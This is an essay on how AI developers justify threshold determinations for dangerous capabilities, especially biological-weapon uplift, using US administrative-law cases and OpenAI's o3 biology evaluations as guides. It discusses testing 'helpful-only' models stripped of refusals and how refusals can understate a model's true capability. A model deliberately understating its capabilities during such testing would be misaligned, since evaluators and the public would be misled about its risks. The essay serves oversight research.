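# Reasoned justification for decisions that an AI system has or has not crossed a danger threshold

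## What a threshold decision is and what it means to justify one

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger safety measures. One common threshold is the ability to help a person with little training make a biological weapon. A threshold determination is the decision that a particular model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it, or may have crossed it. This decision can determine whether a company sells the model to the public, adds filters to it, or stops developing it.

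Most thresholds come from safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set their own thresholds and say what follows from crossing one. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, and nine used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The companies cover largely the same dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make models stronger faster than anyone can make them safe.

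OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model reaches High in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can run the whole engineering cycle through connected laboratory equipment without human intervention. OpenAI has promised to halt further development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards for them. The lower threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is similar to High. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic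 damage.

The word "counterfactual" refers to what the field calls uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. Companies use different baselines for that other help. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world that has only the best models of 2023. With an old baseline, a model can still cross the threshold even if a rival's product already gives the same help. But an old baseline also makes uplift harder to measure, because testers have to keep the comparison group from using today's chatbots.

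The words "meaningful" and "significantly" don't specify a number. A few companies use numerical thresholds. Magic, a firm that builds coding models, promised a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models passed 50% on a public coding benchmark. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science is still developing, and most of the frameworks that METR compared also tend to use them. With a qualitative threshold, somebody has to decide whether the evidence meets the description.

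### Who decides, and where they write it down

OpenAI's process starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies and testing by outside experts. Test scores inform the finding, but OpenAI says the finding also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

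The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members and chair, makes all final decisions, and can make them without the group. A committee of the board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. So, unless the board intervenes, the person who answers for the company's products also decides whether one of them is dangerous enough to hold back. That is a good reason to want the decision explained, though it is not evidence of bad faith. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so these details may change. Anthropic's older policy, version 2.2, similarly left capability decisions to the chief executive and a designated safety officer.

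A regulator can make a determination too. It then acts under a statute, and usually someone affected can challenge it in court.

Outsiders learn of a company's determination mainly through the system card, a report of test results and safety findings that the developer publishes with a model. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, which argue at length how large the risks of its models are. Much of the documentation stays internal. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary. It promises the public only the scope of testing, the results in each category and its "reasoning for the deployment decision", all of which it may redact or summarize. A reason for releasing a model is different from a reason for finding it below a threshold. A company could release a model because its filters are good without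 ever explaining why it thought the filters were or were not required.

Threshold determinations have recently appeared in financial documents too. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a filing in which Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it may soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated AI progress, that it has identified no current model as past it, and that it has not always recognized an acceleration at once. A "not crossed" finding may therefore be wrong for a while before the company knows.

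### Why a test score no longer settles the matter

For some years, the easy justification was that models were too weak to be dangerous. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. The tests behind such statements checked whether a model lacked an ability it would need to cause harm. For example, guiding a novice through making a pathogen requires a good deal of biological knowledge, so a model that fails a biology test cannot give that guidance. This inference is sound provided the testers got the model's best performance, which they can never quite guarantee. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

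Passing a biology test does not show that a model is dangerous, because the dangerous task requires knowledge of biology but may also require much more. A pass also becomes weaker evidence as more harmless models pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 in 100 dangerous models would pass. If only 5 in 100 harmless models would also pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by about 20 (99 divided by 5). Once models have been trained on enough text that 90 in 100 harmless ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.1, so it gives the company almost no evidence of danger, even though the test and the threshold have not changed.

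Anthropic (2026) described this position in February, when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. The original 2023 policy rested on if-then commitments: if a model crossed a certain capability level, the company would bring in stricter safeguards. The levels turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models clearly approached them, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them. It gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Because its models passed most of the quick tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it also could not make a strong case from those tests that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.

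This account comes from Anthropic itself, in a post explaining why it was replacing firm commitments with looser ones. Anthropic gave the ambiguity as one of three reasons, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and the cost of meeting the higher safeguards alone. A skeptic may fairly point out that the thresholds became unclear at about the time they became expensive to meet. But Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in the unclear cases anyway, and the logical point about passes and fails does not depend on anyone's motives. OpenAI had introduced its provision for "holistic judgment" ten months before Anthropic's post.

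In version 3.4 of its rules, in force from July 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot specify in detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its recommendations therefore ask a developer for "a strong argument" that the harm will not follow. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

### One score, two conclusions

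Suppose a developer gives a new model 100 written questions about why a virology experiment went wrong. Practicing virologists average 62 correct answers and the model gets 63. The developer's framework has a threshold like OpenAI's High level: meaningful help to novices in creating a known biological threat. One member of the safety team argues that the model has crossed it:

1. The model troubleshoots virology experiments as well as a virologist.
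2. A novice with a virologist to consult would have a much better chance of producing a pathogen.
3. So the model gives novices meaningful help, and it has crossed the threshold.

A colleague starts from the same score and argues the opposite:

1. The model answers written questions as well as a virologist.
2. Producing a pathogen takes practiced hands, equipment and materials, and the test measured none of these.
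3. So the model does not give novices meaningful help, and it has not crossed the threshold.

Neither argument establishes its conclusion, though both sound reasonable. The first assumes that access to a model with a high test score is equivalent to having a virologist to consult. But experts wrote the test questions and included the details that matter. A novice whose cell culture is dying may not know which details to mention, and may not recognize the right answer among several. The second argument assumes that novices are held back by a lack of practical skill and materials, and that advice cannot make up for this. But a patient adviser might well teach a beginner good technique, or suggest a route that needs less of it. Both arguments lack a stated reason linking the score to harm or its absence, and a more precise score would not provide one.

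More evidence would help, but the team would still have to make judgments. Suppose the developer recruits 40 novices and gives them a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Twenty use ordinary references, and 4 of them succeed. The other 20 also have the model, and 7 succeed. The success rate is 20% without the model and 35% with it, an uplift of 15 percentage points. With groups this small, though, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 12 points to plus 42, so the result is consistent with a model that is no use at all and with one that triples a novice's chances. Even if the uplift were known to be 15 points, the team would have to decide whether that is "meaningful" and whether the harmless task is a good substitute for the harmful one.

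The team can still treat the threshold as crossed because it cannot rule a crossing out, which is a precautionary determination. That decision also needs a reason, since hardly anything in this field can be ruled out with certainty. A company that applied the rule without limit would treat every model as having crossed every threshold.

### Written reasons, disclosed evidence, external review

A duty to justify a threshold decision requires the decision-maker to write down its reasons, disclose the evidence it relied on, and let people outside the organization assess the result.

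Writing out the reasons for a decision exposes gaps in the argument. In the virology example, a system card that printed the score of 63 beside the words "not crossed" would look complete, and only writing out the steps would show that one was missing. Written reasons also let readers hold a company to its earlier reasoning. If the company said in spring that a lack of hands-on skill kept a model below the threshold, and in autumn a model can coach hands-on skill through a camera, readers can ask what has changed. A table of results does not allow that comparison, because it does not show which results the decision depended on.

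Engineers in other dangerous industries have long written such arguments down as safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls the safety case a seminal technique for safety-critical systems and sketches one for an AI model's weapons capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced its own safety cases. A safety case usually covers the whole system, including its safeguards, whereas a threshold determination concerns what the model can do. A developer can therefore make a good case for its safeguards without explaining its threshold determination.

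When the evidence is disclosed, readers can spot reasons that are well constructed but wrong. The developer might write that "a controlled trial found no significant uplift", which is a true description of 4 successes in one group and 7 in the other. A reader who sees the group sizes can tell that the trial was too small to find much. The test questions, the settings under which the model took them and the comparison group's tools can expose similar weaknesses. Disclosure also carries a risk, because a detailed account of where a model helps with pathogens is of some use to a person who wants to make one. Redactions are therefore legitimate, but they could also hide a weak finding.

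External review looks for information missing from the published file. For example, the testers may have run a version of the model that refused a third of the questions, so that its score understated its ability, or the file may leave out an earlier trial that came out worse. The public cannot detect such omissions by checking the published reasons against the published evidence, since the two are consistent. A reviewer with access to the staff, the raw results and the redacted passages might find them. Reviewers also apply a standard that the company did not set. Anthropic itself suggests that third parties should ideally determine which developers' arguments are adequate.

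Review is the part with the most conditions attached in the published policies. OpenAI commits to independent capability testing if it decides that a deployment warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". It later brought in outside assessors, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. They look at alignment, safeguards and monitoring; whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is a separate question. Review without the other two parts is weak, because a reviewer who finds no stated reasons has to guess at them and may approve an argument that the company never made.

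### Promises, statutes and courts

Developers have imposed most of these obligations on themselves. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own framework, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have done more than once. Statutes have begun to add requirements. California's Senate Bill 53, in the provisions that METR reproduces, requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe how they define and assess thresholds. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These provisions cover some evidence and some information about review, but they do not explicitly require the reasoning that leads from a result to a conclusion. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring signatories to justify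 why they consider a model's risks acceptable and to update their report if that justification no longer holds.

Companies tend to keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 with California and the EU in mind. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. To know whether OpenAI had to explain a given determination, a reader must first find out which document it was made under.

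When a United States government agency decides that a product is or is not too dangerous, the law requires it to examine the relevant data and explain how they support the decision, and a court can set the decision aside if the explanation is inadequate. No court has that power over a company's voluntary finding that its model falls below a threshold. The questions judges ask agencies can still help assess such a finding, because judges, like the people assessing it, must check an expert decision without making it themselves.

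## The airbag case: how American courts test an agency's reasons

In October 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets safety standards for cars, repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Four years earlier it had estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Insurance companies sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court held that NHTSA had not adequately explained the repeal. Justice White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) is still the standard account of what an American court looks for in an agency's reasons.

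The Court was applying the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires judges to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Judges had come to read those words as requiring them to check closely whether an agency's reasons and evidence support its decision, but not to make the decision themselves. Lawyers call this hard-look review. It owes much to Harold Leventhal, a judge on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency decisions. As McKarcher (2012) notes, the Supreme Court took from Leventhal the demand for a "reasoned analysis" when an agency changes course.

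### How the rule came and went

When the Department of Transportation issued Standard 208 in 1967, it required only ordinary seatbelts, and too few people wore them. The department then turned to passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. One kind is the airbag, which inflates when a sensor detects a crash. Another is the automatic seatbelt, which stays attached to the door and moves into place by itself.

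By 1981 the department had issued about 60 notices on the subject. It proposed passive restraints in 1969 and later set an August 1975 deadline for full front-seat protection. In the meantime carmakers could install an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred the department from requiring it. In 1976 Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints feasible and affordable but suspended the requirement because he expected public resistance. His successor, Brock Adams, restored it within months, with a phase-in from the 1982 to the 1984 model year. In 1981, under a new president, Secretary Andrew Lewis reopened the rulemaking, citing the car industry's economic difficulties, and the department then repealed the requirement.

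NHTSA based its decision on a change in carmakers' plans, not on a failure of the technology. In 1977 it had assumed that carmakers would put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and drivers would be able to detach most of these belts permanently. NHTSA concluded that it could not reliably predict a rise in belt use of even 5 percentage points. The rule would cost about $1 billion to implement, and the agency feared that an expensive rule with little benefit would turn the public against safety regulation.

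This argument is reasonable, but it applies only to detachable belts. If many drivers would detach them, a requirement that carmakers can meet by installing them may not be worth $1 billion. NHTSA, however, had repealed the requirement for passive restraints of any kind, including airbags.

### What the Court found missing

NHTSA's statement never discussed requiring airbags alone, though the agency still accepted that airbags worked. So White reasoned that even if the agency was right that the belts would not protect people, it had justified only an amendment to stop carmakers from using them. All nine justices agreed on this.

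The carmakers' lawyers offered the Court reasons for rejecting an airbag rule, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. The Court refused to consider these reasons because NHTSA had not given them. The agency also could not rely on the industry's choice of belts. *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (Bolinder, 2026), by a law professor who favors light review of agencies, quotes the Court's remark that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost." NHTSA had to discuss an airbag rule because airbags were already an option under the existing rule and the agency itself had found them effective, but the Court did not require agencies to discuss every alternative that anyone can imagine.

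The justices split five to four on the detachable belts. Surveys of drivers whose cars had automatic belts showed more than double the usual rate of belt use. NHTSA answered that many of those cars also had interlocks and that their buyers were not typical, and the Court accepted this as the kind of expert judgment that judges should leave alone. But the Court objected that the surveys' failure to prove an increase in belt use did not show that there would be none, and that NHTSA had ignored an obvious reason to expect one. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts occasionally. Once an occasional user reattached an automatic belt, it would keep working until somebody detached it, so inertia would favor belt use. The agency's own studies had found that inertia helped explain why so few people used ordinary belts.

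NHTSA had also considered belts that could not be detached, but only as part of a category that included the hated interlock. It said people feared being trapped after a crash. But in 1978 it had accepted that the release mechanism on such belts would not cause serious problems of that kind, and it did not explain why it had changed its mind.

The industry argued that "substantial uncertainty" about a rule's benefits was reason enough to repeal it. The Court agreed that data often fail to settle a question and that an agency may then act on its judgment, even with no direct evidence for its conclusion. But the agency cannot justify its decision just by citing uncertainty. It must explain what the available evidence shows and, as a rule, why it is acting before looking for more. This part of *State Farm* bears most directly on AI thresholds. The developer in the earlier example, with its trial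 of 40 novices, is about as uncertain as NHTSA was. By the Court's reasoning, the developer may still decide, but inconclusive results alone are not a reason to decide one way rather than the other.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, thought NHTSA's explanation of the detachable belts, "while by no means a model", was adequate. He also thought a new administration could reasonably weigh the same costs and benefits differently. The justices disagreed about how good an agency's stated reason has to be, but none of them defended giving no reason at all.

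The Court listed four grounds on which a judge would normally call an agency's rule arbitrary:

- The agency relied on considerations that Congress did not mean it to weigh.
- It wholly ignored an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence it had.
- The decision is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

These rest on a general requirement, taken from an earlier case about trucking, that there be a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". NHTSA ignored an important aspect of the problem when it did not consider airbags, and its treatment of belts lacked the rational connection. The Court sent the matter back to the agency without reinstating the rule, so the agency could have repealed it again with better reasons. Instead, according to a Justice Department brief, the Secretary adopted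 a new passive-restraint requirement, to be phased in from September 1986.

### Reasons, records and motives

*State Farm* leaves open when an agency must give its reasons, what evidence it must show, and whether a judge may doubt its sincerity. Other cases deal with these questions.

The Court's refusal to hear the carmakers' new arguments goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganize it. The Commission found no fraud but denied those shares equal treatment because it mistakenly believed that principles already established by courts forbade such purchases. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, based on its experience of how managers can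 influence a reorganization, but the Court held that the order could be upheld only on the grounds the Commission had used when it issued it. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time relying on that experience, and the Court upheld its decision in 1947. The Court added in that second ruling that an agency must state its basis clearly enough that judges don't have to guess at it.

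So a court can reject an agency's reasons without rejecting its conclusion. This rule applies only to agencies. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that judges regularly uphold statutes and lower-court judgments for reasons that Congress or the lower court never gave. The rule also doesn't require polished writing, as Justice Frankfurter (1943) expressly said in the first *Chenery* opinion.

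An agency's record is the evidence and reasons before it when it decides. The Secretary of Transportation approved federal money for a highway through Overton Park in Memphis, although a statute barred this if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. He made no formal findings, and the lower courts relied on statements prepared for the lawsuit. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, Justice Marshall (1971) sent the case back for review on the full record and said that the trial court could require the officials to testify about their reasons if the record did not reveal them.

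An agency must also show critics its evidence while they can still respond to it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set emission limits for new cement plants without giving manufacturers its test results and methods in time for them to comment, and then answered their technical criticisms poorly. The D.C. Circuit sent the limits back in *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), in an opinion by Leventhal. This duty to disclose has a weaker foundation than the others, since it comes from an appeals court and the 1946 Act does not spell it out. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, questioned its legal basis in 2008.

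The rule on changes of position has become easier to satisfy since *State Farm*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had long tolerated isolated expletives on television, then began to treat them as indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the change in *FCC v. Fox* (2009). Bolinder explains that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new one, but need not prove that the new position is better than the old. It must explain more fully if its new factual findings contradict earlier ones, or if people have relied on the old policy.

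*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned whether an agency's stated reason was its real one. The Secretary of Commerce wanted to add a citizenship question to the census, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had already decided to add the question before his staff looked for a department to request it. The Court found his explanation reasonable on its face but rejected it because it did not match what had happened. Bolinder thinks this was a mistake, since officials often have unstated motives for decisions that they can also justify. He doubts that the Court will reject an explanation on this ground again, and by his count it has not. A reviewer who relies on this case should therefore have evidence, not just a suspicion, that the stated reason does not match what happened.

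### Six questions for a threshold determination

The following list synthesizes the cases above and is meant as a guide to reading the documents in which a developer or government explains a threshold determination. No court uses this list.

1. Was the rule stated? The reader should be able to find the threshold in force that day, with its baseline for uplift and some account of what would count as crossing it. Without these, as the Court said of agencies in 1947, nobody can tell whether the decision was right.
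2. Was the evidence disclosed? *Portland Cement* calls for data and methods, and *Overton Park* adds that the record must be complete, unfavorable results included.
3. Do reasons connect evidence to finding? This is the "rational connection" of *State Farm*, and both arguments in the virology example lack it.
4. Were contrary evidence and alternatives answered? The duty covers important objections and live alternatives. For a company about to write "not crossed", one live alternative is usually "may have crossed".
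5. Was any change of position explained? The change may be in the threshold, in the tests, or in the inference the company draws from the same kind of result.
6. Were the reasons genuine and given at the time? A blog post written after criticism can be informative, but it does not show why the company decided as it did.

The answers cannot simply be added up into a score, because failing the third question is more serious than failing the fifth over a small change of wording. As the second *Chenery* decision illustrates, a badly justified finding may still be correct. A company can also answer all six questions well and be wrong about its model.

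The questions apply equally to "crossed" and "not crossed". In *State Farm*, the carmakers argued that courts should review an agency less strictly when it removes a rule than when it adds one. The Court replied that the standard of review is the same in both cases. A company should likewise give reasons whether it releases a model or holds it back. Many people will feel that release should be harder to justify, because a wrong release could do much more harm than wrongly holding a model back. The wording of the threshold should address that concern by setting how much evidence is required.

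### How much deference is left

Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the Court took a very different tone in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would release nothing harmful once sealed in a permanent store, although no such store existed. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption, saying that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

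This precedent is very favorable to developers, because whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen is the same kind of prediction, and the company knows the model better than anyone. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had acknowledged and discussed the uncertainty, and the Court noted that other figures in the same table were deliberately pessimistic. In *State Farm*, the Court also deferred to NHTSA on how far its surveys could be generalized, a scientific judgment that the agency had explained. Both cases support deferring to an expert who has addressed a hard question, but not to one who has skipped it.

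Readers also have less reason to defer to a company than courts have to defer to an agency. Courts defer partly because agencies know more, and partly because Congress gave them the decision. In the first *Chenery* case, the Court worried that supplying its own reasons would mean taking over a job Congress had assigned to the Commission. An AI developer has the knowledge, but it gave itself the job and it sells the product. A reader can reasonably trust the developer's account of how a test works while giving less weight to its view of whether an uplift is "meaningful".

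Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Thin Rationality Review* (2016) that hard look review has never been as demanding as law students are taught. By their count, as Bolinder reports it, the Supreme Court had ruled on 64 claims of arbitrariness since the term of *State Farm*, and agencies had lost 13% of them, or about eight cases. Without the cases that agencies also lost on statutory grounds, the figure is 8%, or about five. Most of the losses involved an agency that refused to act or that used a test unrelated to its statute. The figures support the view that the Supreme Court's demands are modest. They are weaker evidence of how review affects agencies, since agencies that expect close scrutiny may prepare better records and so win more often.

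A 2007 study by Cass Sunstein and Thomas Miles of judges' votes offers another argument for restraint. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were far more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and Republican appointees did the opposite. Judgments of a company's reasons can also depend on the reader's sympathies, because a reader who distrusts the company can nearly always find another unanswered objection, while a sympathetic reader can nearly always fill a gap. Asking every developer the same questions limits this somewhat.

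In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Court summarized the test as requiring that a decision be "reasonable and reasonably explained". The FCC had relaxed its limits on owning several media outlets in one market, predicting that this would probably not reduce ownership by women and minorities. It had acknowledged gaps in its data and asked for better data, but nobody had supplied any. The Court unanimously upheld the decision and said that the 1946 Act imposes no general duty to commission studies. Under *Fox*, too, an agency can be at fault for ignoring data that it could readily get, but judges cannot demand data that nobody can obtain. A developer could use these cases to defend a determination made without a laboratory trial, provided that it explained why a trial was not feasible and reasoned from the evidence it had.

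The Court was stricter in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The EPA had rejected the ozone plans of more than 20 states and written a single plan for all of them, with limits set by what would be cost-effective across the group. Commenters asked whether the limits would still make sense if some states dropped out. The EPA said that the plan would continue for the remaining states, but did not explain why the limits would still be right for them. The Court put the plan on hold by five votes to four. The majority wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation." In dissent, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the agency's method did not depend on the number of states, so the comment had raised nothing important, and that the EPA had received thousands of comments. The fourth question has a weakness here, because whether an unanswered objection matters is partly a scientific judgment, and a reviewer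 who gets it wrong may fault an expert for ignoring something trivial.

A year later the Court moved back toward deference. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Surface Transportation Board had approved a new railroad in Utah after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit threw out the approval because the study said too little about the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges owe an agency substantial deference on how much detail such a study needs and where it should stop. The environmental statute in that case prescribes a procedure and no particular result, so the decision may not reach every kind of agency finding. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) had meanwhile ended judges' deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes, but it left reasoned decision-making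 as a separate test. (Deference to an agency's reading of its own rules is a different doctrine again.)

Bolinder concludes that a court should strike down a decision only if it is irrational, unexplained or malicious, and that the *State Farm* dissenters were right about the belts. The Court has not gone that far. It has not overruled *State Farm*, and in *Ohio v. EPA* it acted on a single unanswered comment. In recent cases, though, courts have consistently asked little about whether an explanation is the best available, while remaining willing to be severe when there is none. The six questions are best applied in the same way, because if a determination fails even on a lenient reading, the fault is hard to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

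### Does review make agencies slow?

Critics have long said that hard-look review makes agencies that expect a lawsuit take years over each rule, or stop making rules. The courts were responsible for only some of the time that Standard 208 took. According to a Justice Department brief, the 1984 version came after nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation. During that period, Coleman suspended the requirement in 1976 and Lewis reopened it in 1981, both for their own reasons. After the Supreme Court ruled in June 1983, the Transportation Department needed only about a year to produce a new rule.

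In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that NHTSA had largely retreated from ambitious new standards to recalls of defective cars, where judges gave it less trouble. They blamed judicial review for much of the change. If they are right, the main harm of review is the loss of rules that the agency never attempted, which can't be measured by timing the rules it finished.

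Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee looked for ossification in much larger sets of federal rules. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they found little sign that procedural requirements generally kept agencies from acting, or from acting in reasonable time. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), they examined the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990 and also found that the department could issue many rules fairly quickly. Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most rules are minor and attract no lawsuit, so a count of all rules can hide long delays in the few that matter. This criticism seems fair and relevant here, because a decision that a frontier model is safe to release is more like a contested airbag rule than a routine notice.

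The evidence for defensive writing is easier to see. The 1946 Act requires an agency to include with a rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. For major rules, these statements, called preambles, now often run to hundreds of pages, because an agency might lose in court over any comment it leaves unanswered. Length does not guarantee that a decision will survive review. In *Seven County*, the appeals court overturned the approval of a railroad despite a 3,600-page study.

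A developer that publishes reasons voluntarily faces no injunction, so the risk of delay is much smaller. It must still spend staff time on writing, and new models come out quickly. But if the people who made a determination cannot explain it in a few pages soon afterward, their reasons may not have been clear. The greater danger is that a company will become defensive if it expects outsiders to scrutinize its reasoning. It may have lawyers write the explanation, hide a weak inference among hundreds of test results, or choose a threshold so vague that no finding can contradict its determination. It might also follow NHTSA's example and make fewer formal determinations. A reviewer can discourage some of this by giving credit to a company that explains its decision briefly and admits the weakest point in its reasoning.

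### What carries over to a private developer

Under the 1946 Act, courts can review only final action by a government agency, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains, and a person must generally have suffered a concrete injury to bring a case. The six questions can therefore show that a company's finding under its own safety framework is poorly justified, but not that it is unlawful. If a statute requires a developer to publish something, its wording determines what the developer must provide. European Union law has its own duty to give reasons.

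Readers of a system card cannot order a company to produce its record, as a judge can with an agency. When the card does not mention an objection, they cannot tell whether the staff missed it or discussed it at length. They can fairly say only that the company has not shown that it considered the point. The same caution applies to motive. In the census case, litigation brought out documents that revealed the real sequence of events. Outsiders rarely have such documents about a company. Every developer has a commercial interest in the outcome, but that interest does not prove that its stated reasons are false.

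Companies also do not have to invite public comment. The EPA lost in *Ohio* because it had not adequately answered a specific question that someone raised before it decided. A developer usually announces its finding along with the model, so the public has no earlier chance to object. Contrary evidence then has to come from the company's own results, from outside testers it has let in, or from critics after the release. A reviewer should expect a developer to answer objections that it knew about or could easily have foreseen, but not ones that somebody first thought of six months later.

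Legal scholars have applied these doctrines to AI for some years, mostly to the government's own use of it. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies could use machine learning in their decisions and still meet the law's demand for reasons. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger were more worried. They argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that when an agency buys a system with policy choices built into its design, officials may never deliberate about those choices, and that courts should require evidence that they did. In both works, the difficulty is that a machine's output may come without an explanation that people can follow. In a threshold determination, by contrast, people make a decision about a machine, and they can always explain their decision even though they may not fully understand the model.

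Finally, nobody can send a developer's decision back for better reasons. The Securities and Exchange Commission had to return to its *Chenery* order and give reasons that matched its experience, and the Department of Transportation had to consider airbags. A company that receives the same criticism can ignore it. If it later publishes better reasons, they should count as a new justification from the date it gives them, which is how the Court treated the Commission's second order.

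## OpenAI's o3 and the biological-risk reports of 2025

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI adopted version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. A day later it released o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a smaller model, o4-mini. They were the first models it judged under the new version. Its Safety Advisory Group found that neither reached the High threshold in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, so OpenAI did not have to write the safeguards report that the framework requires for High models.

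The biology finding is a good first case because OpenAI published a fair amount of evidence for it. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) described four biology tests, gave human scores for three, and admitted that its models were close to the threshold. It did not explain how it reached the finding from the test results.

### Four tests and one finding

OpenAI ran the tests on the versions it planned to launch and on "helpful-only" versions, internal copies trained to answer even unsafe requests. A helpful-only version shows what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

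| Test | Content | Human comparison | Result for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers on five stages of making a biological threat, from idea to release | None | Helpful-only version above 20% at every stage; launch version refused all operational planning |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions, some of them with images | Average 40% | Above the average |
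| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short-answer questions about errors planted in published laboratory protocols | 19 PhD scientists: median 42%, consensus 54% | Below the consensus; only the helpful-only version with web browsing beat the median |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions whose answers are known mainly to people who have done the work | PhD experts: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Above the 80th percentile, below the consensus |

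Whether o3 looks dangerous depends on which human score it is compared with. It never beat the expert consensus on the two tests that had one. But on tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by working in a lab, it did better than about four in five individual experts. A novice who wants help would be lucky to find even one such expert, so the individual scores seem at least as relevant as the consensus. OpenAI did not say which comparison it had relied on.

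The ProtocolQA result raises a similar problem. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to test a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. The helpful-only version of o3 with browsing fits this description best, and it was the only version that beat the median expert. OpenAI had a reason to be wary of that score, since a model with web access may look up an answer it could not have worked out. This is a flaw in a test of reasoning, but it matters less when measuring how much the model would help an attacker, because the attacker also has a browser.

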